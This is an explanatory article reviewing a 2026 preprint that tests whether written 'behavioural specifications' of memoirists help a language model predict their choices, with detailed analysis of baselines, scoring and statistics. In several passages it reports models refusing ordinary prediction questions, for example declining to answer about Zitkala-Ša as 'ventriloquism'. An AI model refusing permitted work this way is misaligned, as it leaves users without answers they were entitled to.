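# When a behavioural specification of a person helps a language model, and when it is unnecessary or harmful

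## What a behavioural specification is and how its effect has been tested

A behavioural specification is a written account of how a particular person reasons, chooses and acts. Someone gives it to a language model along with a request, so that the model can predict what that person would do, advise them, or act for them. Suppose an assistant handles letters for Philip Gilbert Hamerton but has no information about him, and one letter invites him to organise an exhibition. The assistant can decline to guess whether he will accept, or it can assume that he would do what most people do with a flattering offer. An account of how Hamerton has dealt with public duties, money and his own working time would give it a better basis for predicting his answer.

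Hamerton was a nineteenth-century English writer, and the exhibition comes from a real test question. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) asked a language model several hundred questions of this kind, with and without giving it a specification of the person. The preprint, dated 14 May 2026, describes a method for writing specifications and a method for measuring what they add.

Commercial memory systems such as Mem0, Letta, Supermemory and Zep store what users have told an assistant and fetch it when it looks relevant. Their makers compete on tests of recall, such as whether a system can find what a user said about a job several sessions ago. Gulaya argues that recall leaves out how a person gets from facts to a decision, since two people with the same facts may decide differently. One objection is that a capable model can work this out from the facts, in which case a separate specification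 adds little but length. Deciding between these views requires comparing a model given only the facts with one given the facts plus a specification.

A specification consists of general patterns and the conditions under which each applies, so that a model can apply them to situations the person's record never mentions. Several other kinds of personal information can look like a specification. A list of facts gives separate details about someone, such as an employer, an allergy or the year of a move. A raw record is the person's own text, such as letters, chat logs or a memoir. A demographic profile places the person in groups by age, country or occupation, so a prediction from it is about the group. A one-line role prompt (Gulaya's example is "You are a 45-year-old skeptical accountant from Toronto") sets a tone and an occupation, but a model can stay in that character without predicting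 any real accountant's decisions.

Any of these materials can be used to build a digital twin, a model prompted or trained with one real person's data to answer as that person would. Any of them can also do harm, for example through over-personalisation, which means using personal information when the request does not call for it or when doing so is inappropriate.

### How a specification is made

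Gulaya's specifications come from Base Layer, an open-source program that he develops. It works in five steps.

1. Import. A script loads the source text, which may be a book, a journal or an exported chat history, into a local database and removes duplicates.
2. Extract. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the company Anthropic, reads the text and writes short statements about the person. Each has a subject, a predicate and an object, and the model must take the predicate from a fixed list of 46, among them "avoids", "refuses to", "values" and "fears". As it reads on, it adds new statements, updates old ones, deletes those that later text contradicts and skips repeats.
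3. Embed. A small embedding model turns the source passages into lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. This makes the source searchable, so a reader can trace a later claim back to the text behind it.
4. Author. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, writes three layers of the specification. It writes each from the extracted statements alone, without seeing the other layers.
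5. Compose. Claude Opus 4.6, larger again, merges the three layers and a sample of facts about the person's identity into one brief in continuous prose.

The whole process costs about one dollar for an autobiography of 50,000 to 150,000 words.

Of the 46 predicates used to extract facts, 23 concern behaviour, values or emotions and only seven concern biography, because Gulaya wanted to steer the extraction away from things one could look up, such as a birthplace or a school. The list also leaves out what other people thought of the person and any statement that one thing caused another. The "facts" in his experiment are therefore already selected for what they reveal about conduct, and include "avoids confrontation" and "values craft over speed". Comparing them with a specification means comparing loose behavioural statements with general rules made from the same material. It does not show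 how a specification would compare with the dates, places and preferences in an ordinary user profile.

The anchors layer lists eight to twelve numbered axioms that the person seems to reason from. The core layer is an essay-like account of the person's values, beliefs and self-image. The predictions layer lists numbered rules of the form "in this kind of situation, expect this". The model receives these three layers and the brief together, which total about 7,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), or about 5,000 English words.

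One of the predictions for Saint Augustine, for example, applies when someone asks him to account for a failure of his own. The model should predict that he will immediately describe in detail what he did, including the pleasure or pride he took in it, and reach a resolution only afterwards. He does not begin by defending himself or playing the matter down. The entry lists signs that it applies, such as a quarrel in which he was at fault or a moment of intellectual dishonesty, and tells the model not to hurry towards the resolution. It ends with a false-positive warning that the pattern does not apply when Augustine is analysing somebody else's failure, since a model might otherwise make him confess at any mention of the word "failure".

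Some entries are less well bounded. An anchor for the Indian memoirist Sunity Devee describes her as explaining events first by divine providence. Its activation condition covers life decisions, loss, politics, marriage, reform and anything someone describes as fortunate or unfortunate, which excludes few questions about a person's life. Gulaya says anchors also include false-positive warnings, but the example he prints has none.

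Because the extracted statements keep their links to the source, a reader can check a claim by tracing the model's answer to a pattern, then to the facts behind it, and then to the passages those facts came from. Gulaya does this for a question about whether Sunity Devee would reconsider when her husband was disappointed at missing an opportunity because of her. The model answered that she typically would not, relying partly on an anchor that puts spiritual integrity above social consequences. The two supporting facts he prints are both about her parents: her mother would never tolerate anything her conscience told her was wrong, and her father believed conscience and divine duty guided him when he accepted a marriage proposal. Applying these facts to the daughter may well be sound, but it is an inference, and she would be the one to dispute it.

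### The people and the questions

A specification can read convincingly and still be wrong, so Gulaya tested whether it helps a model predict conduct that the specification's author had not read about. He used 14 public-domain autobiographies, from Augustine's *Confessions* to the early twentieth-century writings of Zitkala-Ša, a Yankton Dakota author. The other autobiographers include Bābur, who founded the Mughal empire; the conquistador Bernal Díaz del Castillo; Rousseau; the formerly enslaved writer Olaudah Equiano; and the Japanese educator Fukuzawa Yukichi. The books range from about 25,000 words (Hamerton) to about 423,000 (Bābur).

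He split each book into two halves by chapter. Base Layer wrote the specification from one half, and the questions came from the other. These questions are called held-out because neither Base Layer nor the answering model receives the half that contains the answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote the questions. It read the reserved half in windows of 5,000 characters, copied a passage that showed what the person did or thought, and wrote a question that the passage answered. Its instructions were to leave out names and dates that would give the answer away. The questions cover ten topics: decisions, values, relationships, conflict, learning, risk, creativity, stress, career and change over time. There are 39 questions for each person, 546 in all. Gulaya searched for questions that repeated seven or more consecutive words of the reserved text and found none.

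Some of the 546 questions are recall questions, which a model can answer from a stated fact about the person. Most are interpretation questions, which a model can answer only by extending the person's known patterns to a new situation.

### What the model received

Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave the answers. Its instructions were always to predict how the named person would respond, in that person's voice and based on their demonstrated patterns. The prompt had no instruction to commit to an answer or to hold back. The study compares seven conditions, which differ only in the added context.

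| Condition | Context added to the question | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None; the model relies on its training | 0 |
| Specification | The three layers and the brief | 7,000 |
| Facts | Every statement extracted from the first half of the book | 10,000 |
| Facts and specification | Both of the above | 17,000 |
| Raw text | The half of the book from which the specification came | 163,000 |
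| Raw text and specification | Both | 170,000 |
| Another person's specification | A document of the same form about someone else | 7,000 |

The lengths are averages for the people the model had the least information about. Bābur's memoir was too long for the model, so the raw-text condition used a shortened version, and there is no result for him in the condition that combined raw text with the specification.

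The last row of the table is the wrong-specification control, in which the model receives a stranger's specification. It tests whether a long, well-organised document improves answers merely by encouraging the model to sound like somebody in particular. If so, a stranger's specification should do nearly as well as the right one. Gulaya ran the control in two ways, once with strangers chosen to be distant from the subject in culture and period and once with strangers drawn at random. In further conditions, the model received what the commercial memory systems retrieved, with and without a specification added.

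### How the judges scored the answers

Five models served as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Each compared an answer with the reserved passage, without being told which condition had produced the answer, and returned one digit.

| Score | Wording on the scale | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses or off-base | The model declines, or answers about the wrong person or matter |
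| 2 | Wrong prediction | It makes a prediction about the right person, and the prediction is wrong |
| 3 | Right domain wrong outcome | It finds the relevant area of behaviour but not what the person did |
| 4 | General direction correct | It gets the drift of the person's conduct |
| 5 | Predicts specific outcome | It matches what the passage records |

Gulaya averaged the five scores for each question, then averaged the results across each person's 39 questions, so that every person counts equally in the overall result. Averaging treats all steps on the scale as the same size, and a model gains a full point by guessing wrongly instead of abstaining (declining to predict for lack of evidence).

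A question about Mary Seacole, the Jamaican nurse who worked in the Crimean War, illustrates the scale. The model was asked how she typically responds when a delirious patient takes her for a member of his family. In the reserved passage, she could not bring herself to correct a dying man, and she thought the mistake had soothed him. With nothing added, the model wrote that it had no documented instances, and the judges gave it an average of 1.80. With the facts, it noted that none of them covered the case, and scored 2.80. With the specification alone, it answered that she keeps up the connection because the delusion is a mercy, and scored 4.20. With both the facts and the specification, it got a 5 from every judge. With Bernal Díaz's specification instead, it wrote that the document seemed to describe someone from the Spanish conquest, and scored 1.40.

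Two differences in this example need separate names. Lift is the score with some added context minus the no-context baseline, which is the score with nothing but the question. For Seacole's patient, the lift from facts and specification is 5.00 minus 1.80, or 3.20. Added value over facts is the score with facts and specification minus the score with the same facts alone, here 5.00 minus 2.80, or 2.20. (Both figures follow from the printed scores.)

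Before scoring, Gulaya chose the lift from facts and specification together as the study's main test. That lift includes whatever the facts would have achieved alone, so it does not isolate the specification's effect. The lift was largest for the nine of the 14 people with a low baseline, meaning a no-context score of 2.0 or less. Averaged over all 546 questions, the specification added 0.08 of a point over facts alone. Gulaya picked the example of Seacole's patient as an illustration, and it is a very favourable one.

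### Limits of the evidence

Gulaya founded Base Layer, the project whose specifications he tested. He declares this interest, funded the work himself and has published the data, code and analysis plan, so others can check his calculations. The paper is a preprint, and the reviewers he thanks for comments on earlier drafts are language models.

All 14 subjects are dead authors of published memoirs. Memoirists choose what to include and shape it into a coherent story, and this shaping affects both halves of each book. Success on the reserved half therefore shows that a specification captures how memoirists present themselves across chapters. A living user's emails, purchases and hurried decisions may be much less consistent. Translators also shaped some of the texts. Gulaya counts three translated books, those of Augustine, Bābur and Cellini, but Rousseau, Bernal Díaz, Ebers and Fukuzawa did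 not write their memoirs in English either, which brings the total to seven of the 14.

The answering model may also have been trained on the held-out text, since these books are freely available online. Gulaya checked 60 of the largest improvements for copied phrases and found two that memory of the book would best explain. This suggests that copying was rare in those cases, but a model can reproduce the gist of an episode from its training data without repeating the words.

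No human scored the answers. Gulaya considered human scoring feasible but spent the effort on more conditions and more model judges instead. He tested the judges on constructed answers whose correct scores he knew, and left two Google models out of the main panel after one of them marked down a word-for-word copy of the right passage. The remaining five agree well on order, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.93 for every pair. They agree less on the scores themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Gulaya treats 0.667 as substantial reliability and 0.8 as high. The ranking of conditions is therefore more trustworthy than a difference of a tenth of a point between them.

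The judging prompt, as printed, includes only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, a possible problem that Gulaya does not discuss. Middling and top-scoring answers averaged about 2,800 characters, so if the study used this version, the judges received roughly half of a typical answer, and any prediction after the cutoff was missing. The printed prompt also omits the question, although Gulaya lists it among the things each judge receives.

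Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, wrote the questions, answered them and helped score the answers. To test whether using one model for all of these steps produced the result, Gulaya had GPT-5.4 write new questions and gave those for three of the people to two other answering models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The specification helped in five of the six combinations of person and model. He presents both as models from outside Anthropic, but Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's, so only the three Gemini results come from another company's model. The main figures still come from Haiku, a small model released in October 2025. A stronger model might already know more about each person, or find more of the patterns in the facts unaided, and in either case a specification would add less.

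Specifications vary from one run to the next. Gulaya repeated the last two steps three times for each of three people, using the same facts and the models' most repeatable setting. The new documents covered much the same patterns but shared few sentences. The lift from facts and specification had a standard deviation of about 0.10 points between runs. That is small compared with the differences between people, but large enough to matter when a person's lift is near zero. Augustine's lift was 0.11 in the main study but negative in two of the three reruns.

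No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. Anyone who attempts one will need the frozen copy of Base Layer 0.2.0 that Gulaya keeps with the study's data, because the program is still being developed and no longer matches the version he tested.

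## Measuring what the model already knows about the person

A specification is useful only if it improves on what the model would have answered without it, so it makes sense to first measure how well the model predicts the person from their name alone. This no-context baseline takes little work to measure, and in Gulaya's study it roughly separates the people whom added context helped from those whom it hurt. The baseline is easy to misread, though, because the benefit is calculated by subtracting it, and this alone produces much of the relation between the two.

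### Running the baseline test

1. Write held-out questions from a reserved part of the person's record.
2. Put each question to the model with the person's name and the usual instructions, but without facts, source text or a specification.
3. Score each answer against the reserved passage and average the scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every model that will work for the person.

The last step matters because models differ in what they have learned about a person. Gulaya reports that baselines for one person vary by 1 to 2 points between models, which is at least as much as a specification usually adds. A baseline measured on one model is therefore a poor estimate of the baseline on another.

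For a private person, the reserved material might be last month's letters or messages. The baseline will probably be low. It was low even for nine of the 14 published autobiographers, and Gulaya infers that it would be low for most users of AI systems too. He tested no living users, but a model seems unlikely to have more information about a private person's habits of mind than about a published author's.

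The baseline reflects guessing as well as knowledge. The scale scores a wrong guess above a refusal, so a model that guesses freely looks better informed than one that declines to answer. A model can also guess some answers from how people usually behave. Most people, for example, would comfort a dying man. Asking the same questions with the name replaced by a description such as "a nineteenth-century nurse" would show how much of the baseline comes from general expectations about people.

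An average also hides large differences between questions. A model can have information about the famous episodes of a person's life but not about the rest. Without context, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored exactly 1, the bottom of the scale, on 225 of the 546 questions, mostly because it declined to answer, and 3 or more on 116. It scored 1 on 37 of the 39 questions about Sunity Devee but on only two about Equiano. Its average for Augustine was fairly high, at 2.58, but it scored 1 on eight of the questions about him.

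### Who gained and who lost

When the prompt included both facts and the specification, scores rose for all nine people with low baselines, by an average of 0.89 of a point. Among the five people with baselines between 2.0 and 3.0, scores rose slightly for Cellini, Rousseau and Augustine, but fell by about a third of a point each for Zitkala-Ša and Equiano. Gulaya added Benjamin Franklin as an example of someone the model knows well and excluded him from the statistics for the other 14. Franklin's score fell by 0.13 with facts and the specification, and by 0.40 with the specification alone.

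| Person | No context | Specification alone | Facts and specification | Lift from facts and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebers | 1.02 | 1.54 | 2.07 | +1.05 |
| Hamerton | 1.26 | 2.63 | 2.77 | +1.51 |
| Bābur | 1.76 | 1.91 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Zitkala-Ša | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.02 | −0.32 |
| Equiano | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.42 | −0.35 |
| Franklin | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.65 | −0.13 |

A low baseline leaves room for improvement but does not guarantee much of it. Haiku knew even less about Georg Ebers, a German writer, than about Hamerton, but its final score for Ebers was 0.70 lower. Gulaya partly attributes the low score to Ebers's specification, whose warnings against claiming too much led the model to decline to answer. The baseline scores for Bābur and Mary Seacole were almost equal, at 1.76 and 1.77, but hers rose by 0.82 and his by 0.25. Something other than prior knowledge must explain that difference,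 perhaps the quality of the specification or the difficulty of the questions.

The small changes in the middle group deserve little weight. Judging from the spreads Gulaya reports, lift varies by about a point from one question to the next. An average over 39 questions then has a standard error of roughly 0.15, which is how far it would typically move with a different set of questions. The gains for Cellini, Rousseau and Augustine are no larger than that. The losses for Zitkala-Ša and Equiano are about twice as large, so they are more likely to be real. But the facts alone also lowered both scores, so the specification is not the only possible cause.

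Franklin's average score fell only slightly, but his scores on individual questions changed a lot in both directions. Adding facts and the specification raised his score on 15 of 40 questions and lowered it on 20. The biggest gains, of 1.80 and 1.60 points, came on situations that his *Autobiography* does not describe directly. On another question, Haiku scored a perfect 5.00 without the added material and 1.80 with it. Franklin is only one person, and his questions came from an older set in which two questions repeat wording from the reserved text.

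### Results by question

Since a model can know about one part of a person's life and not another, Gulaya also grouped the 546 questions by the score each received without context. The lifts are again from facts and specification together.

| Score without context | Questions | Average lift | Share of questions that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 225 | +1.32 | 94.2% |
| Above 1 and below 2 | 110 | +0.66 | 78.2% |
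| 2 to just below 3 | 95 | +0.04 | 39.0% |
| 3 to just below 4 | 82 | −0.47 | 25.6% |
| 4 or more | 34 | −0.99 | 8.8% |

The same tendency appears within the questions for each of the 14 people. The limits of the scale account for some of the pattern, because an answer that starts at 1 cannot get worse, and one that starts at 4.5 can gain only half a point but can lose three and a half. The table is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for supplying a specification only for questions that the model would otherwise answer badly.

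### Why low baselines give large lifts by arithmetic

Gulaya's main result, which he calls a gradient, is that a specification helps more when the model knows less about the person. He fitted a straight line to the baselines and lifts of the 14 people. Its slope was −0.96, so on that line a person whose baseline is one point higher gains 0.96 of a point less. The line accounts for 82% of the variation in lift, which makes the relation look unusually strong.

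The scores with facts and specification hardly depend on the baseline. They average 2.44, and a line fitted to them against the baseline has a slope of +0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to +0.33. If everyone ends up at about the same score, the people with the lowest baselines must have gained the most.

For example, added context could bring the scores of four invented people all to 2.4, or it could raise each person's score by half a point.

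| Person | No context | With context, if all reach 2.4 | Lift | With context, if all gain 0.5 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 2.4 | +1.4 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Bruno | 1.5 | 2.4 | +0.9 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Clara | 2.5 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| David | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

When everyone reaches 2.4, each extra point of baseline takes exactly one point off the lift, so the slope is −1. When everyone gains half a point, the slope is 0. In general, if X is the baseline and Y is the score with context, then

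slope of (Y − X) on X = (slope of Y on X) − 1.

In the real data, the flat line for scores with context has a slope of 0.04, so the steep line for lift has a slope of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Both lines describe the same fact. Stroke researchers have met the same problem when asking whether patients with worse initial impairment recover more. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* derives the equivalent identity and treats the regressions on recovery and outcome as two forms of one relationship.

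The slope of −0.96 is thus correct, and it rules out equal gains for everyone, which would require the scores with context to have a slope of 1. But it adds nothing to the finding that those scores are flat. Any text that brought everyone to about 2.4 would produce the same slope, whether by informing the model about Anna or by interfering with what it already knew about David.

Gulaya tried to confirm the slope with a permutation test. He kept each person's baseline, randomly reassigned the 14 lifts among the people and fitted a new line, repeating this 10,000 times. The random slopes averaged zero and none was as steep as the observed −0.96, so he reports a p-value below 0.0001.

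Shuffling the lifts separates them from the baselines used to calculate them. In the invented example, Anna might receive David's lift of −0.6, which would put her score with context at 0.4 on a scale that starts at 1. In the real data, Ebers might receive Equiano's lift and end at 0.67. The test therefore compares the real slope with results that the experiment could not have produced, and it rejects chance even if the scores with context are unrelated to the model's knowledge of the person.

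An appendix to the paper contains a more suitable version of the test. Gulaya shuffled the scores with context and then subtracted each person's baseline, so that every random data set included the same arithmetic as the real one. The resulting slopes averaged −0.998, and the observed slope of −0.96 was not unusual among them (p = 0.77). He concedes in the appendix that the arithmetic forces the slope, yet he still cites the test on shuffled lifts as support in the main text. His other checks, resampling the people and leaving out Hamerton, do not help because they still subtract the baseline from a nearly constant score.

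Zero is the wrong point of comparison for a correlation between a starting score and the change from it. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, also about stroke, gives a standard case in which scores before and after treatment are unrelated but equally spread out, and this correlation is −0.71.

### Why noisy scores exaggerate the pattern

Sorting questions by their baseline scores also distorts the results through regression to the mean. Unusually high or low scores tend to be closer to average on a second measurement. Suppose Haiku usually scores 3 on a question but happens to phrase its baseline answer well and gets 4. The question goes into the top group. With the specification added, Haiku gets its usual 3, and the table shows a one-point loss that the specification did not cause. An unlucky baseline answer produces a false gain in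 the same way.

Gulaya reran 16 of the cases that had improved most in the study, using the original specification. The new scores were 1.44 points lower on average, and nine of the 16 moved by more than a point. He attributes this to variation between runs, but some fall was to be expected because he had picked cases whose scores had risen so much.

The same effect must inflate both ends of the table by question, by an unknown amount. Disagreement among the judges probably affects the group at exactly 1 the least, because an average of 1 requires all five judges to give the lowest score. The answers in that group could still differ on another run.

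*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) distinguishes regression to the mean, which arises from imperfect measurement, from the effect of how researchers calculate change scores. Removing one can leave the other in place.

Using separate questions for the baseline and the lift would deal with the measurement problem. For each person, a tester could draw 20 of the 39 questions at random to estimate the baseline, then ask the remaining 19 with and without context to calculate the lift. A lucky answer among the 20 could then raise the baseline without lowering the lift. For results by question, the tester could run the no-context condition twice, using one run to sort the questions and the other to calculate the lift. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a guide to this kind of analysis, also recommends repeated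 measurement as a general approach.

Using separate questions would not remove the arithmetic link between baseline and gain. Even with perfect measurement, if Anna and David both ended at 2.4, their gains plotted against their baselines would still lie on a line with a slope of −1. To find out whether prior knowledge affects how well the model does with a specification, one has to check whether the scores with context rise or fall with the baseline.

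### What the results still support

Added context does seem to bring people's scores closer together. The scores Gulaya prints give a standard deviation of about 0.55 for the 14 baselines and about 0.25 with facts and specification. Oldham's method tests for this kind of convergence by correlating each person's change with the average of their two scores. Random error of equal size in both scores does not bias it towards a gain for those who started low. For these 14 people, the printed scores give a correlation of about −0.66. *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study in another field, combines Oldham's method with a random comparison that includes the arithmetic, and both checks would suit a larger study of specifications.

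Because scores converge, the baseline test can help predict who will benefit from a specification. If people end up at about 2.44 with facts and specification, scores are likely to rise for those who start well below that level and fall for those who start well above it. The break-even baseline is therefore somewhere near 2.4, but it is better treated as a range than an exact value, since the five people with baselines between 2.34 and 2.77 had lifts ranging from −0.35 to +0.15 in no clear order.

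The break-even point is the level the model reaches with context, so it also depends on the particular model, questions, scale and specifications. A better specification that raised this level to 3.2 would help many of the people who now appear to benefit little from one. There is ample room for improvement, since the current level of 2.44 lies between "wrong prediction" and "right domain wrong outcome".

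The flat line also does not extend to people whom the model knows very well. Extending it to Franklin's baseline gives a predicted score of about 2.5 with context, a loss of roughly 1.3 points, but he actually scored 3.65. Similarly, questions that started at 1 averaged 2.32 with facts and specification, while those that started at 4 or more still averaged at least 3.01. The model evidently keeps much of what it knows when given a specification. A high baseline is a reason to expect little benefit from the specification, but not to expect serious harm.

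### Whether the baseline carries over to other models

The table compares Gulaya's check on two other answering models with the original results for the same three people. Each figure is the lift over that model's own no-context baseline. Ranges come from different ways of combining the judges' scores.

| Person | Claude Haiku 4.5, original questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, new questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, new questions |
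|---|---|---|---|
| Ebers | +1.05 | +0.77 to +0.97 | +0.16 to +0.20 |
| Yung Wing | +0.52 | +1.34 to +1.68 | +0.43 to +0.54 |
| Zitkala-Ša | −0.32 | +1.04 to +1.30 | −0.03 |

Seven of the nine results are positive. The weakest support comes from Gemini, the only model here that Anthropic did not make, which had two modest gains and one change close to zero.

The specification of Zitkala-Ša raised Sonnet's score by more than a point but lowered Haiku's by a third of a point. Anyone who had measured her baseline only on Haiku would have withheld a specification that considerably improved Sonnet's answers. The two models answered different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is still a good reason to test each model separately.

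Sonnet often declined to predict, which may explain why it didn't gain less for Zitkala-Ša, even though a larger model might be expected to know more about her. It declined in 21.2% of its answers across the conditions of this check, compared with 7.5% for Haiku in its own, much larger set and 0.5% for Gemini. A model that often declines will have a low baseline even for people it knows something about, so it has more to gain from a document that leads it to answer. Gemini almost never declined, so it had little to gain in this way. This explanation fits the figures, but three people are too few to establish it.

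### The precedent in factual retrieval

Researchers found a similar pattern for facts before anyone applied it to specifications. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) examined when retrieval is better than relying on the model's memory. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the model's prompt.

They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, from a public database of facts. A typical question asks for someone's occupation or a film's director. They measured fame by monthly Wikipedia page views, then tested ten models with and without the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph. This design avoids much of the difficulty in Gulaya's analysis, because page views are a measure of prior knowledge that does not come from the model's own scores and so is not affected by lucky answers.

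Without retrieval, models did better on famous subjects, and larger models improved mainly on those. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects and made little difference or did harm with famous ones.

For GPT-3 overall, retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and spoiled 10%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. Mallen and colleagues found that the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected answers but only 14% of the spoiled ones. The harm thus came largely from unhelpful paragraphs that led the model away from answers it had given correctly without retrieval. If specifications work in the same way, Franklin's losses should be concentrated on questions where his specification was wrong or irrelevant, and a more accurate one would reduce them.

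Mallen and colleagues' remedy was to retrieve selectively. For each type of question, they used a separate set of examples to find the popularity below which retrieval improved accuracy, and they skipped the search for anything more popular. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. The threshold depended on the model. Small models needed retrieval for nearly every question, while GPT-3 used it for only 40% when paired with one common search method. The baseline test applies the same idea to people and has the advantage of measuring the model's performance directly instead of inferring it from fame.

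*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle rarely mentioned facts, supports the basic finding. It concludes that retrieving for every question often hurts when the model's own memory is good enough. To decide when to retrieve, newer systems tend to use signs of the model's uncertainty instead of page views. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that makes this decision between steps of a model's reasoning. Its measure of uncertainty about names identified gaps in the model's knowledge, especially for subjects that appear in fewer than 100 documents. An assistant might use a similar signal to decide, for each question, whether to consult a specification.

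*With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that retrieval programs have blind spots for rare names, so retrieval can fail for the obscure subjects on which the model most needs it. Putting the whole specification in the prompt avoids this problem, because no program has to find the relevant part. A memory system that searches thousands of stored facts about a user can still miss the relevant ones.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) provides the most direct recent parallel. It stored new facts in two small models and then tested whether retrieval still helped. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), answered 90% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 92% with it. The smaller model, with 1.7 billion, answered 82% correctly without retrieval and did worse with it, because a wrong passage in the prompt could displace an answer the model had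 learned. A model's resistance to misleading context may therefore matter as much as its knowledge, but a no-context baseline measures only its knowledge.

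## Telling questions that need interpretation from questions that need a fact

A specification can improve some answers about a person and worsen others. Gulaya's clearest evidence of this comes from Supermemory, one of the commercial memory systems. For each question, Supermemory retrieved up to ten of the facts extracted from the first half of the book. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered twice, first with only those facts and then with the specification added. Adding the specification lowered the average score by only 0.05 points, but 110 of the 546 scores changed by a point or more, with 57 rising and 53 falling.

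Anyone who could predict these changes would attach the specification only where it helps. Based on the answers, Gulaya describes three possible effects of adding a specification to a set of retrieved facts. It can supply a pattern that the facts lack, lead the model to theorise instead of giving a plain answer, or lead it to refuse.

### When the facts leave the answer open

One question asks about Fukuzawa's attitude to visiting friends whose households have a doubtful reputation. In the held-out passage, he writes that he visits without hesitation, even when a young wife is home alone, and that the gaiety of such places does not bother him.

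The retrieved facts were closely related to this question but did not answer it. They showed that Fukuzawa kept away from the pleasure quarters and behaved as a respectable man should. Given only these facts, the model produced a guess that he would be selective and cautious, with a note that the facts did not address the question. This answer scored 2.00. Given the specification, which includes a prediction that Fukuzawa conforms outwardly while keeping his own convictions, the model produced the answer that he would visit freely, treat the visit as a private matter between host and guest, and refuse to make a show of disapproval. That answer scored 4.20.

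The specification changed what the model inferred from the facts. Fukuzawa would probably avoid disreputable friends if he avoided the pleasure quarters out of moral disgust, but he had no need to if he was keeping up respectable conduct for practical reasons.

The result was similar with facts from Mem0. Ebers recalls that he arrived full of beautiful ideals and suspected from the first day how many obstacles he would meet. From the facts, the model predicted patience and fortitude, which would suit almost anyone. With the specification, it predicted his disillusionment with the institution, and the score rose by 1.20.

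A model can have all the extracted facts about a person and still predict behaviour wrongly. In one question, the model had to predict how Bernal Díaz, who served under Hernán Cortés in the conquest of Mexico, would expect Cortés to behave when offered help during a strenuous activity. In the held-out passage, Cortés is about to climb the 114 steps of a temple and refuses to let anyone take his arms. With every extracted fact in the prompt, the model predicted that he would accept help, and scored 2.00. With the specification added, it predicted that he would refuse, because he led by visible exertion, and scored 4.80. Gulaya concludes that the model needed a principle connecting the facts and did not work it out unaided.

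The wrong-specification control weakens this conclusion. Given only Sunity Devee's specification, the model also predicted a refusal, but on grounds of simplicity and spiritual discipline, and scored 4.60. A stranger's specification did almost as well as the right one combined with all the facts. On this question, any document that steered the model away from its usual prediction that people accept help might have produced the gain. A tester should try someone else's specification on the same question before concluding that the right one supplied a missing pattern.

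### When the facts already give the answer

Yung Wing was a Chinese reformer educated in the United States. One question asks how he explains complex technical concepts to non-specialists. In the reserved passage, he says "in plain words" that a country needs general machinery before it can make specialised machinery. He then lists lathes, planers and drills, which could make the machines for producing guns and engines.

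With Supermemory's facts, the model predicted that Yung Wing would rely on practical observation, translate between technical and ordinary language, and start from the basics. This prediction scored 4.20. With the specification, the model predicted that he would make himself the indispensable mediator, reframe the matter strategically, and join practical aims to moral ones, which scored 1.80. Gulaya admits that the judging accounts for part of the drop in score, since a judge comparing an elaborate answer with a plain passage may mark it down even if it describes the behaviour soundly. But an assistant drafting Yung Wing's explanation would still need the plain version.

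A pattern that holds in general can also be wrong on a particular occasion. In one of the held-out passages, Ebers makes an unqualified religious affirmation. Given Mem0's facts, the model predicted that he would respond positively and deeply, and it scored 3.60. With the specification, it brought in his resistance to coercion and his preference for love over duty, added conditions to its answer, and scored 2.00.

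The Yung Wing question, "How does he approach explaining technical concepts?", sounds like a request for interpretation, but it behaved like a recall question because the facts Supermemory retrieved happened to be enough to answer it. Nobody could have told from the wording alone that the specification should be left out. If Supermemory had retrieved less useful facts, the same question might have needed the specification. Anyone sorting questions therefore has to consider the facts supplied as well as the question.

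### When the model refuses

Another question asks how Zitkala-Ša would show her acceptance of fate when facing execution. The reserved passage is a speech by someone who calmly awaits the gallows. With Supermemory's facts, the model predicted that she would keep her composure, and its answer scored 3.00. With the specification, which contains norms about dignity and honouring testimony, it refused to answer, on the grounds that inventing first-person testimony for her would be a kind of ventriloquism. All five judges gave the refusal a score of 1.

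Zitkala-Ša never faced execution. The speech belongs to the condemned young man who narrates her short story "The Soft-Hearted Sioux". Gulaya notes elsewhere that the question rests on a false premise, but he treats the speech as her own when he discusses the refusal. The model gave a poor reason for refusing, since it could have answered in the third person. But the best response would have been to reject the premise, so the two-point drop is weak evidence of how much harm the refusal did.

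A better example is the question of how Elizabeth Keckley, who bought her freedom from slavery and became Mary Todd Lincoln's dressmaker, explains her decision not to visit her mother's grave. In the reserved passage, her decision surprises the Garlands, the family that had enslaved her. She gives them no explanation and remarks that the reason is not difficult to understand. The reason appears only in the reserved half of the book, so no memory system could retrieve it. Gulaya compared five systems on this question, including Base Layer's own simple search.

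| Source of the facts | Score with facts | Score with facts and specification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Layer | 3.4 | 1.0 | −2.4 |
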